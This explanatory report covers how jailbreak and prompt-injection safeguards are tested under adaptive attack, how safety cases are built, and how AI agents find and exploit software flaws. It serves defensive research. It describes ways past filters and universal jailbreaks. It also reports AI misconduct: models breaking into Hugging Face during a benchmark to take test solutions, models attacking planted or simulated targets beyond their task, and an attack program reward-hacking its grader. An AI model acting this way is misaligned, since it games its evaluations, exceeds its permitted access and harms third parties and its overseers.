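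If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, a result of zero would still be compatible with attackers succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios. In an earlier test, attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, but an adaptive attacker later succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, or 2.09% with extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The tests may have differed, so the newer model was not necessarily weaker, but a developer who had relied on the earlier result would have been too confident.

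People who favour architectural limits argue that training can never give enough assurance. Willison considers a defence that works 99% of the time inadequate for security. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

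The better choice depends largely on the worst thing an agent can do. A 2% chance of a successful attack may be acceptable if the result is a misleading summary, but not if it is an emptied bank account, and no published attack success rate is low enough to rule that out against a persistent attacker. The case for architectural defenses is therefore stronger for agents that make payments, handle private data or take other actions that are hard to undo than for agents that only read public material. For the higher-risk agents, it holds even if they complete fewer tasks.

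Developers can apply different limits to different actions. Tallam and Miller suggest letting an agent read openly available data after a basic check, asking the user to confirm changes within the user's own files, and keeping CaMeL's full checks for emails, payments and other irreversible steps. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the agent that reads customer comments on the bookshop's server could do only what a customer can do, so a planted instruction to send out the shop's passwords would fail even if the agent tried to obey it.

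## How safeguards are attacked in order to test them

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence. Ma and colleagues revised their attacks over six rounds and got 28% of them past the filter PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues tested the same filter with a search that could query the target up to 800 times per case, and succeeded in 71% of cases. The two teams used different models as the agent, so the extra effort may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who saw only the lower figure would greatly overestimate PIGuard. Before testing a safeguard, developers have to decide which attackers it must stop, then find testers who are at least as capable as those attackers.

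### Setting up the test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends five steps. The institute is a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, and it asks developers to:

1. state what the safeguards must prevent, who might attempt it, and what the developer is assuming;
2. list the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out altogether and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time;
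3. gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting or checking some of it;
4. plan regular reassessments, because people find new jailbreaks after release;
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

A tester has to be able to check whether the safeguards meet the requirement. A company rule against malicious cyberattacks only tells users how to behave. The institute would turn it into a requirement that the safeguards stop users from carrying out such attacks, preferably with a description of the attacker. For the agent that checks the bookshop's server, a developer might require that the safeguards stop someone with $1,000, a week to spare and no security training from making the agent break into a server without permission.

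In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight, Kritz and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming research has the wrong priorities. They want researchers to test against clear product rules before testing for abstract social biases, and to imitate what real attackers would do to a whole system. Microsoft's red team specifies both the system it is attacking and the person it is imitating, as it describes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

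The methods available to an attacker also depend on their access to the model. Someone who has the model's weights can calculate how each change to the input affects the output. A customer of a company's API may see the probability the model assigned to each token, while an ordinary chatbot user sees only the reply. Nasr and colleagues also recommend telling human testers how the defence works, since security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the design.

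The resources testers should put into an attack depend on what the developer wants to learn. Nasr's team used plenty of computation because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A company worried about lone amateurs needs to know how long its safeguards would delay them.

Testers also need to measure the model without its safeguards. If the unguarded model can't find the flaw in the bookshop's server, a failed jailbreak is no evidence that the safeguards work. Testers can also grade answers against the unguarded model's. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives. On this scale, a garbled answer gets a low score even if the model did not refuse.

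Automated graders make it less work to judge whether attacks succeed, but attackers can fool them. In one of Nasr's experiments, the attacking program learned that repeating a string many times raised its score, a form of reward hacking that showed little about the defence. The team therefore checked all its attacks by hand. Comparing an answer with the unguarded model's answer doesn't measure how much damage it could do. A proposed severity scale for jailbreaks is meant to measure that.

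After the developer repairs the safeguards, testers need to try new attacks as well as the original one, because the repair may block only that version. This retesting was incomplete for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red-teaming for cyber and biology before release. The AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

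### Experts, crowds and programs

Expert testers can study an unfamiliar defence and invent an attack for it, but they are scarce, and a small team can try only so many ideas. Many therefore use software to try more attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute's red team responded to one refusal by sending the model thousands of automated prompts until it complied.

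Public competitions attract people with a wider range of ideas. Nasr's team ran one with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The average success rate in such a competition can be misleadingly low because it counts attempts by beginners and repeated submissions of the same attack. Whether anyone succeeded is usually more informative. Participants also pursue whatever the rules reward, which in this competition was short attacks.

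A bounty pays people for reporting weaknesses and can continue for as long as the product is available. Anthropic's bounties for testing its Constitutional Classifiers drew thousands of hours of work, though experts working outside one bounty found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed. Intigriti, which runs bounty programmes, suggests in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* that a public programme with a narrow scope can allow testing at scale and identify good researchers. A private programme gives the developer more control and can grow gradually.

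Bounties reveal only the jailbreaks that people choose to report. Someone who can sell a jailbreak for more than the bounty, or who wants to use it, has a reason to keep quiet. Clymer's team therefore imagines a developer that also buys jailbreaks on black markets if an amateur attacker could afford them. Even people who want to report a jailbreak may not have a good way to do so. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that the current reporting system doesn't work.

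Automated search is the easiest method to repeat after every repair. Microsoft's red team says its tool PyRIT helps people find serious weaknesses faster and cover more kinds of risk. Automated attacks are also starting to threaten strong defences. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can automate red-teaming of sandboxes as well as models.

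Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search in 29 cases that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them may have tried a case that the search attempted once. Only three participants attempted all 29 cases; the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The researchers also noticed no completely new strategies among the automated attacks, so for now a developer who relies on automation alone will probably miss some weaknesses.

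### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers had already learned to distrust easy tests of defences for image classifiers. After the discovery of adversarial examples, they proposed many defences but often tested them only against existing attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images.

A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained a common reason for false confidence in defences. The usual attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. Some defences added a step, such as rounding the pixel values, that made the gradient misleading or impossible to calculate. The usual attacks then failed, but the images that could fool the network still existed.

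Athalye's team designed attacks to get around the added steps. For example, when calculating which pixels to change, they replaced a step that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. They found this kind of problem in seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and broke six completely and one partially.

Testing with adaptive attacks then became more common, but it still missed weaknesses. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the designers had generally tried to test them with adaptive attacks. An attack designed for a particular defence can still be weak, and designers have little incentive to spend months trying to break their own defences.

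Nasr and colleagues think research on language models has fallen below the standard of a decade ago. Many researchers test defences against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, even though attackers will write new ones. Others run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence or giving it much computation.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr's team, with members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, tested twelve defences for language models. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. All the new attacks repeated the same cycle of proposing, scoring and revising. The team used four types of attacker:

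- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal calculations to choose tokens. They are still unreliable on text, and the team used them on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to attack. For each case, the model had 32 sessions of five attempts, and training reinforced the approaches that scored best.
- **Search** keeps a collection of attacks and has a language model write variations on them. Another model scores each result from 1 to 10, because a simple pass or fail would not show which failures came close.
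- **People** wrote attacks in the competition, where they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions.

The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence. The table shows results for prompt-injection defences on simulated office, messaging and travel tasks. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, because the defence tested there, MetaSecAlign, is itself a trained version of Llama 3.3.

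| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Search attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside content | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
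| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 5% | 96% | 73% |

The other four defences did no better. RPO, which adds a specially optimised safety instruction to the prompt, failed against 98% of attacks that used reinforcement learning. Circuit breaking, the training method that tries to disrupt harmful activations, failed against all of them. StruQ, another form of training against prompt injection, also failed against all of them. Data Sentinel checks whether outside content has distracted a model from a secret test task. The attackers bypassed it every time and got the main model to perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about as accurately as it did with no defence.

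Filters often missed attacks that resembled ordinary office notes, because blocking those attacks would also have meant blocking many harmless notes. MELON, another defense, runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the search got past MELON 76% of the time without using any information about its design. An attacker who knew the design could write instructions that took effect only in the original run, which raised the success rate to 95%.

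Participants in the human competition beat all 40 challenges without being told whether a defence was present. They succeeded 265 times against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, 123 against filters in the strictest setting and 69 against MELON. In some cases, MELON made individual attempts less likely to succeed. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut the success rate from 11.1% to 0.4%, but a persistent attacker could still succeed.

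These experiments are strong evidence that the original tests were too easy, but weaker evidence that the defences are useless. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would have raised these rates, though they did not test this. They also say filters are worth having against casual attackers.

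The experiments did not cover designs such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before the agent reads any outside content. Most of the chosen attacks would have been impossible against such a design, so testing one would have revealed little.

### What no successful attacks can show

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts against a safeguard and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of 1,000 failures is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The largest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that would make this chance 5%:

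$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.3\%.$$

If $n$ attempts to break a safeguard all fail, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is roughly $3/n$, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, the limit is 0.3%, or about 3,000 successes in a million attempts, though the true rate could be much lower or even zero. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million failures in a row.

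Attempts are often less independent than they look. If the 1,000 attempts are 100 variations on each of ten methods, and all variations on a method succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made only ten independent attempts, and the limit is about 26%.

The limit also applies only to attempts like those in the test. In Nasr's experiments, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 80 cases, so the rule of three would put its success rate below about 4%. The automated search then found new attacks, which this limit did not cover, and succeeded in 75% of cases.

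FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,500 attacks made from published techniques and found no universal jailbreaks, which suggests that fewer than about 0.2% of such attacks would be universal. But according to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks the institute had reported, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. The institute still expected further red-teaming to find similar attacks.

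### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The AI Security Institute also measures how much time experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This measure can distinguish between two safeguards even if experts eventually break both. The institute counts a jailbreak only if it reliably produces answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The table combines figures from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a talk by the institute's red-team leader, Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, and the reports on OpenAI's 2026 models.

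| System | Type of request | Expert time needed |
|---|---|---:|
| A leading system from 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another leading system, six months newer | Biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| One model in Davies' talk | Biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Malicious cyber requests | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Malicious cyber requests | hours, for some jailbreaks |

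The first two rows show a roughly fortyfold increase in effort. The testers broke the older system with a publicly known weakness, but had to invent a new jailbreak for the newer one. The 2026 figures don't extend this trend, because they concern cyber requests, and safeguards can be much stronger for one subject than for another. The drop from seven hours to six therefore doesn't show that progress stopped. Six hours may even be an improvement on the ten minutes that Davies gives for requests outside biology, though the models and requests differ.

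Money and effort spent on defences seem to affect a model's resistance to attack more than its general ability does. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvements to investment in defences such as separate classifiers and extra training. Openly available models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

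Expert time is an imperfect measure. Two experts may take very different amounts of time, and one lucky idea can decide the result. Testers may also use software that took months to build, and the reported hours might not include that time. Like a success rate, the number of hours means little without a description of the testers and their tools.

### From test results to a safety case

A developer still has to decide whether seven hours, or seventy, is enough. Clymer and colleagues try to answer this with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their safety case covers a hypothetical AI assistant and amateur attackers who each have less than $30,000 and little relevant experience. These attackers need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm.

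Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers they get per hour spent getting around the safeguards. Constant account bans would disrupt this work, so the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. Another team estimates the penalty by finding out how long it takes to get a new account.

The developer then uses these times to estimate the yearly risk:

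$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the average damage if one succeeds. The function $f_T(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. Safeguards reduce the risk by making attackers spend longer to reach the same chance of success. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day and spends $E(r)$ days getting around safeguards for $r$ requests, then

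$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{without}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Suppose an amateur needs 300 answers to have a 20% chance of success, and can use ten a day. This takes 30 days without safeguards and 90 with them. If 20 people start each year, but only ten would continue for 30 days and only one for 90, safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 2 a year to 0.2. The developer subtracts the number expected without any AI assistant, perhaps 0.1, to find how much risk the assistant adds.

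A universal jailbreak can undo most of this benefit. If it takes seven hours to find and then works for all 300 requests, it adds about one working day to a 30-day project. But if the developer finds and blocks each jailbreak after a day, the attacker needs a new one every day and would spend 210 hours finding them. If each jailbreak works for ten days, the total is only 21 hours. Halving the time a jailbreak works therefore delays the attacker as much as doubling the time needed to find one, provided that later jailbreaks are no easier to find.

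Clymer's hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that its classifiers detect or that people report or post online. It also keeps testing after release. If the predicted risk from these tests exceeds the chosen limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With settings chosen only for illustration, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects. The argument doesn't work for attacks that take a few days or a few requests, which the researchers leave as an open problem. For example, someone who used a jailbroken agent to break into the bookshop's server might finish in an afternoon.

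The safety case depends on several other claims:

- The test requests represent what real attackers would ask for.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the product.
- The model behaves the same way in the test as it does for the public.
- The testers are more skilled than the amateurs, with at least as much money and information, and earn more if they succeed.
- Apart from routine repairs, the developer doesn't train the safeguards on the testers' attacks, which could make them strong only against those testers.

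Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. A developer can choose pessimistic values, but doing so for every input may cause a false alarm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the approach as one option among several. A developer could instead argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that society can withstand the misuse.

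Even good tests may underestimate real attackers, who are far more numerous than testers and can keep trying for months. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find a jailbreak, and 1,000 hobbyists each search at a hundredth of the expert's speed. If their efforts add up, the group will find it in about 42 minutes. Anyone who reads about it online can then use it without skill.

Clymer and colleagues reply that the testers only need to outperform individual amateurs, and the AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. To account for shared jailbreaks, the testers keep working after release, search the internet and buy jailbreaks that amateurs could afford. This is a good reply if the developer finds shared jailbreaks quickly and can block them. It doesn't cover a criminal group with its own experts, which could develop a jailbreak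 and never share or sell it.

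## How AI agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities

Whether a jailbroken agent could break into a server depends on how well it can find a flaw, prove that the flaw is real, turn it into a working exploit, and extend the intrusion to the rest of the network. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found many flaws in the Firefox browser but almost never managed to exploit them.

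### Guessing and testing

Security researchers worked by repeatedly guessing and testing long before AI. Suppose a researcher is checking the bookshop's invoice program. If she has its code, she reads it. Otherwise she sends it ordinary requests and watches how it responds. She then guesses what the programmer overlooked. For example, the program may never check whether an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. To test this guess, she creates two customer accounts on a copy of the server and uses one to request the other's invoice. Most guesses are wrong, but an error message or an unexpected delay can suggest a better one.

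Minor flaws can be dangerous in combination. One flaw might reveal a little about a program's memory layout, and another might let an outsider change a few bytes of that memory. Neither would do much harm alone, but together they might give an attacker control of the program.

AI agents search for vulnerabilities by repeatedly reading code and testing guesses about it. Carlini, Cheng and their colleagues at Anthropic describe how they used this loop to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company announced in April 2026 and released only to selected partners. Each agent gets a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, along with a short request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, runs the program to test its guesses, and finishes with either a report and a demonstration or a statement that it found nothing. The researchers give each agent a different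 file so that hundreds of agents don't all find the same flaw. Another agent then reviews the reports and discards flaws that hardly matter.

### Why the work suits AI agents

An agent can often check its own success easily. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. Programmers can build a test version of the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and prints a report when it detects such an error. The report gives the agent evidence that doesn't depend on its own judgement. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them turned out to be real.

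Many agents can also search at once. Anthropic ran about a thousand searches on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The search that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which one would find it. The total is therefore a better guide to the cost of finding such a flaw, although it also paid for several dozen other findings.

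The same kinds of flaw also recur. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) cites industry reports that memory errors account for more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. A model that has learned from old flaws and their fixes can look for the same mistakes in new code.

Older testing programs called fuzzers already had some of these advantages. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes, and Google's fuzzing service has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016. But random inputs can take a long time to reach a flaw. The median was 324 days in one study that Wang and Shi's team cites. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that years of fuzzing had missed. The flaw is triggered by a video frame divided into far more pieces than any normal frame. Random testing is unlikely to produce such a frame, but someone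 who understands the code can work out that it would trigger the flaw.

Flaws that don't cause a crash are harder to verify. If the invoice program shows one customer another customer's invoice, a sanitizer won't report an error, because the program is using its memory correctly. The tester has to know who should be allowed to see what. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify, so its results are weaker evidence about other kinds of flaw.

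### Four abilities and their tests

Researchers have built tests for each ability, though the tests overlap. *CVE-Bench* (2025) contains 40 critical flaws in web applications, and in its harder setting an agent has to find a flaw before exploiting it. In CyberGym, the agent has to prove that a known flaw exists. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent such a proof and requires it to produce a working exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many steps.

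| Ability | Test | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | CVE-Bench, harder setting | Access to a running web application | Causing one of eight kinds of harm, such as reading private files | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex, on 34 tasks) |
| Proving it is real | CyberGym | Source code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one | 85.3% (GLM-5.3) |
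| Exploiting it | ExploitGym | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running unauthorised code by means of that flaw | 157 of 898 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Intruding further | AISI's range "The Last Ones" | A foothold in a simulated company network | Completing all 32 steps | 6 of 10 attempts (Claude Mythos Preview) |

### Finding a flaw and proving it

Scores on CVE-Bench's harder setting rose from about 10% in March 2025 to 90% in February 2026, according to results collected in *CyberEvolver* (2026). The comparison is rough because OpenAI left out six of the 40 tasks and auditors later found problems in how the original version judged success. OpenAI has since retired the test because its models had little room left to improve on it.

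CyberGym is larger, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. Human experts take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. When Wang and Shi's team published the benchmark in 2025, the best model, GPT-5, succeeded on 22% of tasks. By 2026, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, succeeded on 85.3%.

An agent can pass a CyberGym task without reproducing the intended flaw. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes a task about a text-layout library in which GLM-5.3 triggered a different flaw but passed because the repaired version happened to fix both. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of GLM-5.3's 1,286 passes triggered the wrong flaw and 10 lacked enough evidence. Excluding these passes leaves a score of 78.8%.

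Ding and Wu also found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks, or 22.4%. In 110 of these, the description and the repair both concerned a different flaw from the one in the original crash report. In others, the supposedly repaired version still contained part of the flaw, so an agent could reproduce the flaw correctly and still fail because its input crashed both versions. Faulty tasks can therefore lower scores as well as raise them, and 78.8% may not be the model's true success rate. They used a language model for many of these judgements and say the verdicts on individual inputs need independent checking.

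Neither CVE-Bench nor CyberGym is a good test of finding new flaws in a large codebase. CVE-Bench is small and nearly solved, and agents in CyberGym's main setting are told roughly what to look for. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) is closer to the real task. Agents must find, trigger and repair a flaw in each of its 920 cases, and the median project has about 613,000 lines of code.

### From a crash to control

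To succeed in ExploitGym, an agent has to run code with rights it should not have; causing a crash is not enough. Each target contains a secret value, the "flag", that the agent can reach only by running such code. Because the agent might reach the flag through a different flaw, another AI agent reads the record of its work and judges whether it used the intended one. In 58 cases that human experts had also judged, the better of two judging agents agreed with the experts every time.

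The 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, the V8 engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and the core of the Linux operating system. Agents had two hours for each flaw. In the main test, the researchers switched off standard defences, such as placing a program's code and data at random memory addresses that attackers can't predict. They then reran the cases in which agents had succeeded, this time with defences switched on.

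| Model | Exploited the intended flaw | Reached the flag through any flaw | Exploited the intended flaw with defences on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, including all those by the four weakest models. Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 cases, more than a quarter of its original total. Anthropic ran that model's trials and helped it with an extra file of instructions that the other models lacked.

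The main score probably understates the ability of the best models. GPT-5.5 reached 90 flags through flaws other than the intended one. The score doesn't count these flags as successes, but a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. The two-hour limit was also too short for some tasks. With a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks near the end.

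Some of the tasks are impossible, because not every memory error can give an attacker control. Nobody has a complete list of which ones can. The benchmark's designers privately estimated that 60–70% of the tasks were exploitable, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If 65% is right, about 584 tasks are solvable, and Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 27% of those and 17% of all 898.

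All these scores come from models tested without the filters that ordinary users face. When Wang and Schiller's team switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. In 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools, and it made no real progress in the rest. The team didn't try to jailbreak the filters.

A smaller benchmark, ExploitBench, breaks exploitation into 16 steps and tests agents on 41 V8 flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report that Mythos Preview used 21 of them to gain full control of the V8 process. No other model they tested did so even once with the standard tools. The same Anthropic team tested models on 12 recent flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation and took the equivalent of $35 million,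 about 75% more than the next best model.

### Moving through a network

Control of one machine is often only the start of an attack. In AISI's range The Last Ones, an agent starts with access to a simulated company network and has to complete a 32-step attack to take over the whole network. The institute estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

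In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. The increase could be luck, because 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 finished the same range in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a simulated 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

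Finishing a range does not necessarily show that a model could break into a well-run company, because the ranges have no defenders or defensive tools and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, even an agent that never made a mistake would finish only $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%, of its attempts. A careful agent might be harder to notice, but these tests don't measure that. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. It plans to add live monitoring and defenders who respond.

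The institute also tracks how long a task models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. If the length starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t)=H_0\,2^{t/d}.$$

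In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time $d$ was 8 months, so task length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 per year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they are exceptions or the start of faster growth.

The test is also nearly too easy for the two models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a task length, so the results understate what the models can do. The human times are also uncertain, since experts have attempted only some of the tasks and the times for the rest are estimates.

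Freely downloadable models are close behind. In July 2026 AISI reported that DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well on its tests as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. Based on its 2025 tests, the institute had put the gap at 6 to 10 months. It warns that the new result doesn't predict how soon such models will match Mythos Preview.

### Cheating and remembered answers

Another weakness of benchmarks built from old flaws is that a model may have read about the flaws in training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the company thinks the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control. Anthropic now mainly tests its models by having them search for unknown flaws, partly because a model can't have memorised those.

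Agents may also look for a benchmark's answers instead of doing its tasks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during an ExploitGym run, and took test solutions from the company's database. A score earned this way does not show how well the models can do the benchmark's tasks, but breaking into a real company is stronger evidence of hacking ability than completing most of those tasks would be.

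To see which models would cheat, OpenAI later took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But in September 2026 AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

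### What Mythos Preview found, and what sceptics make of it

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from real software, where it says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that would have let an outsider crash machines over the internet. It combined a seemingly harmless missing check with a mistake in code that should never have run. Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a FreeBSD file server without logging in. Anthropic staff with no security training could ask for an exploit in the evening and have a working one the next morning.

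Not every flaw led to an exploit. The FFmpeg flaw would be hard to use for anything worse than causing a crash. Mythos Preview also found a way to corrupt memory in software that isolates cloud customers' virtual machines from one another, but couldn't turn it into a working attack.

Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic kept the details private. It published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of some reports so that it could later prove they existed at the time. It also hired experts to review 198 reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Anthropic calculates that if this rate holds for the rest, there are over a thousand more critical flaws. That estimate is quite uncertain, because Anthropic sends the flaws it considers most severe for human review first,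 so the 198 may not be typical.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's Firefox experiment is consistent with this result. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

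The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. Curl, a data-transfer project whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world, had already used several AI tools to check its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in that code and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. However, recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it, depending on how much code the model has to search.

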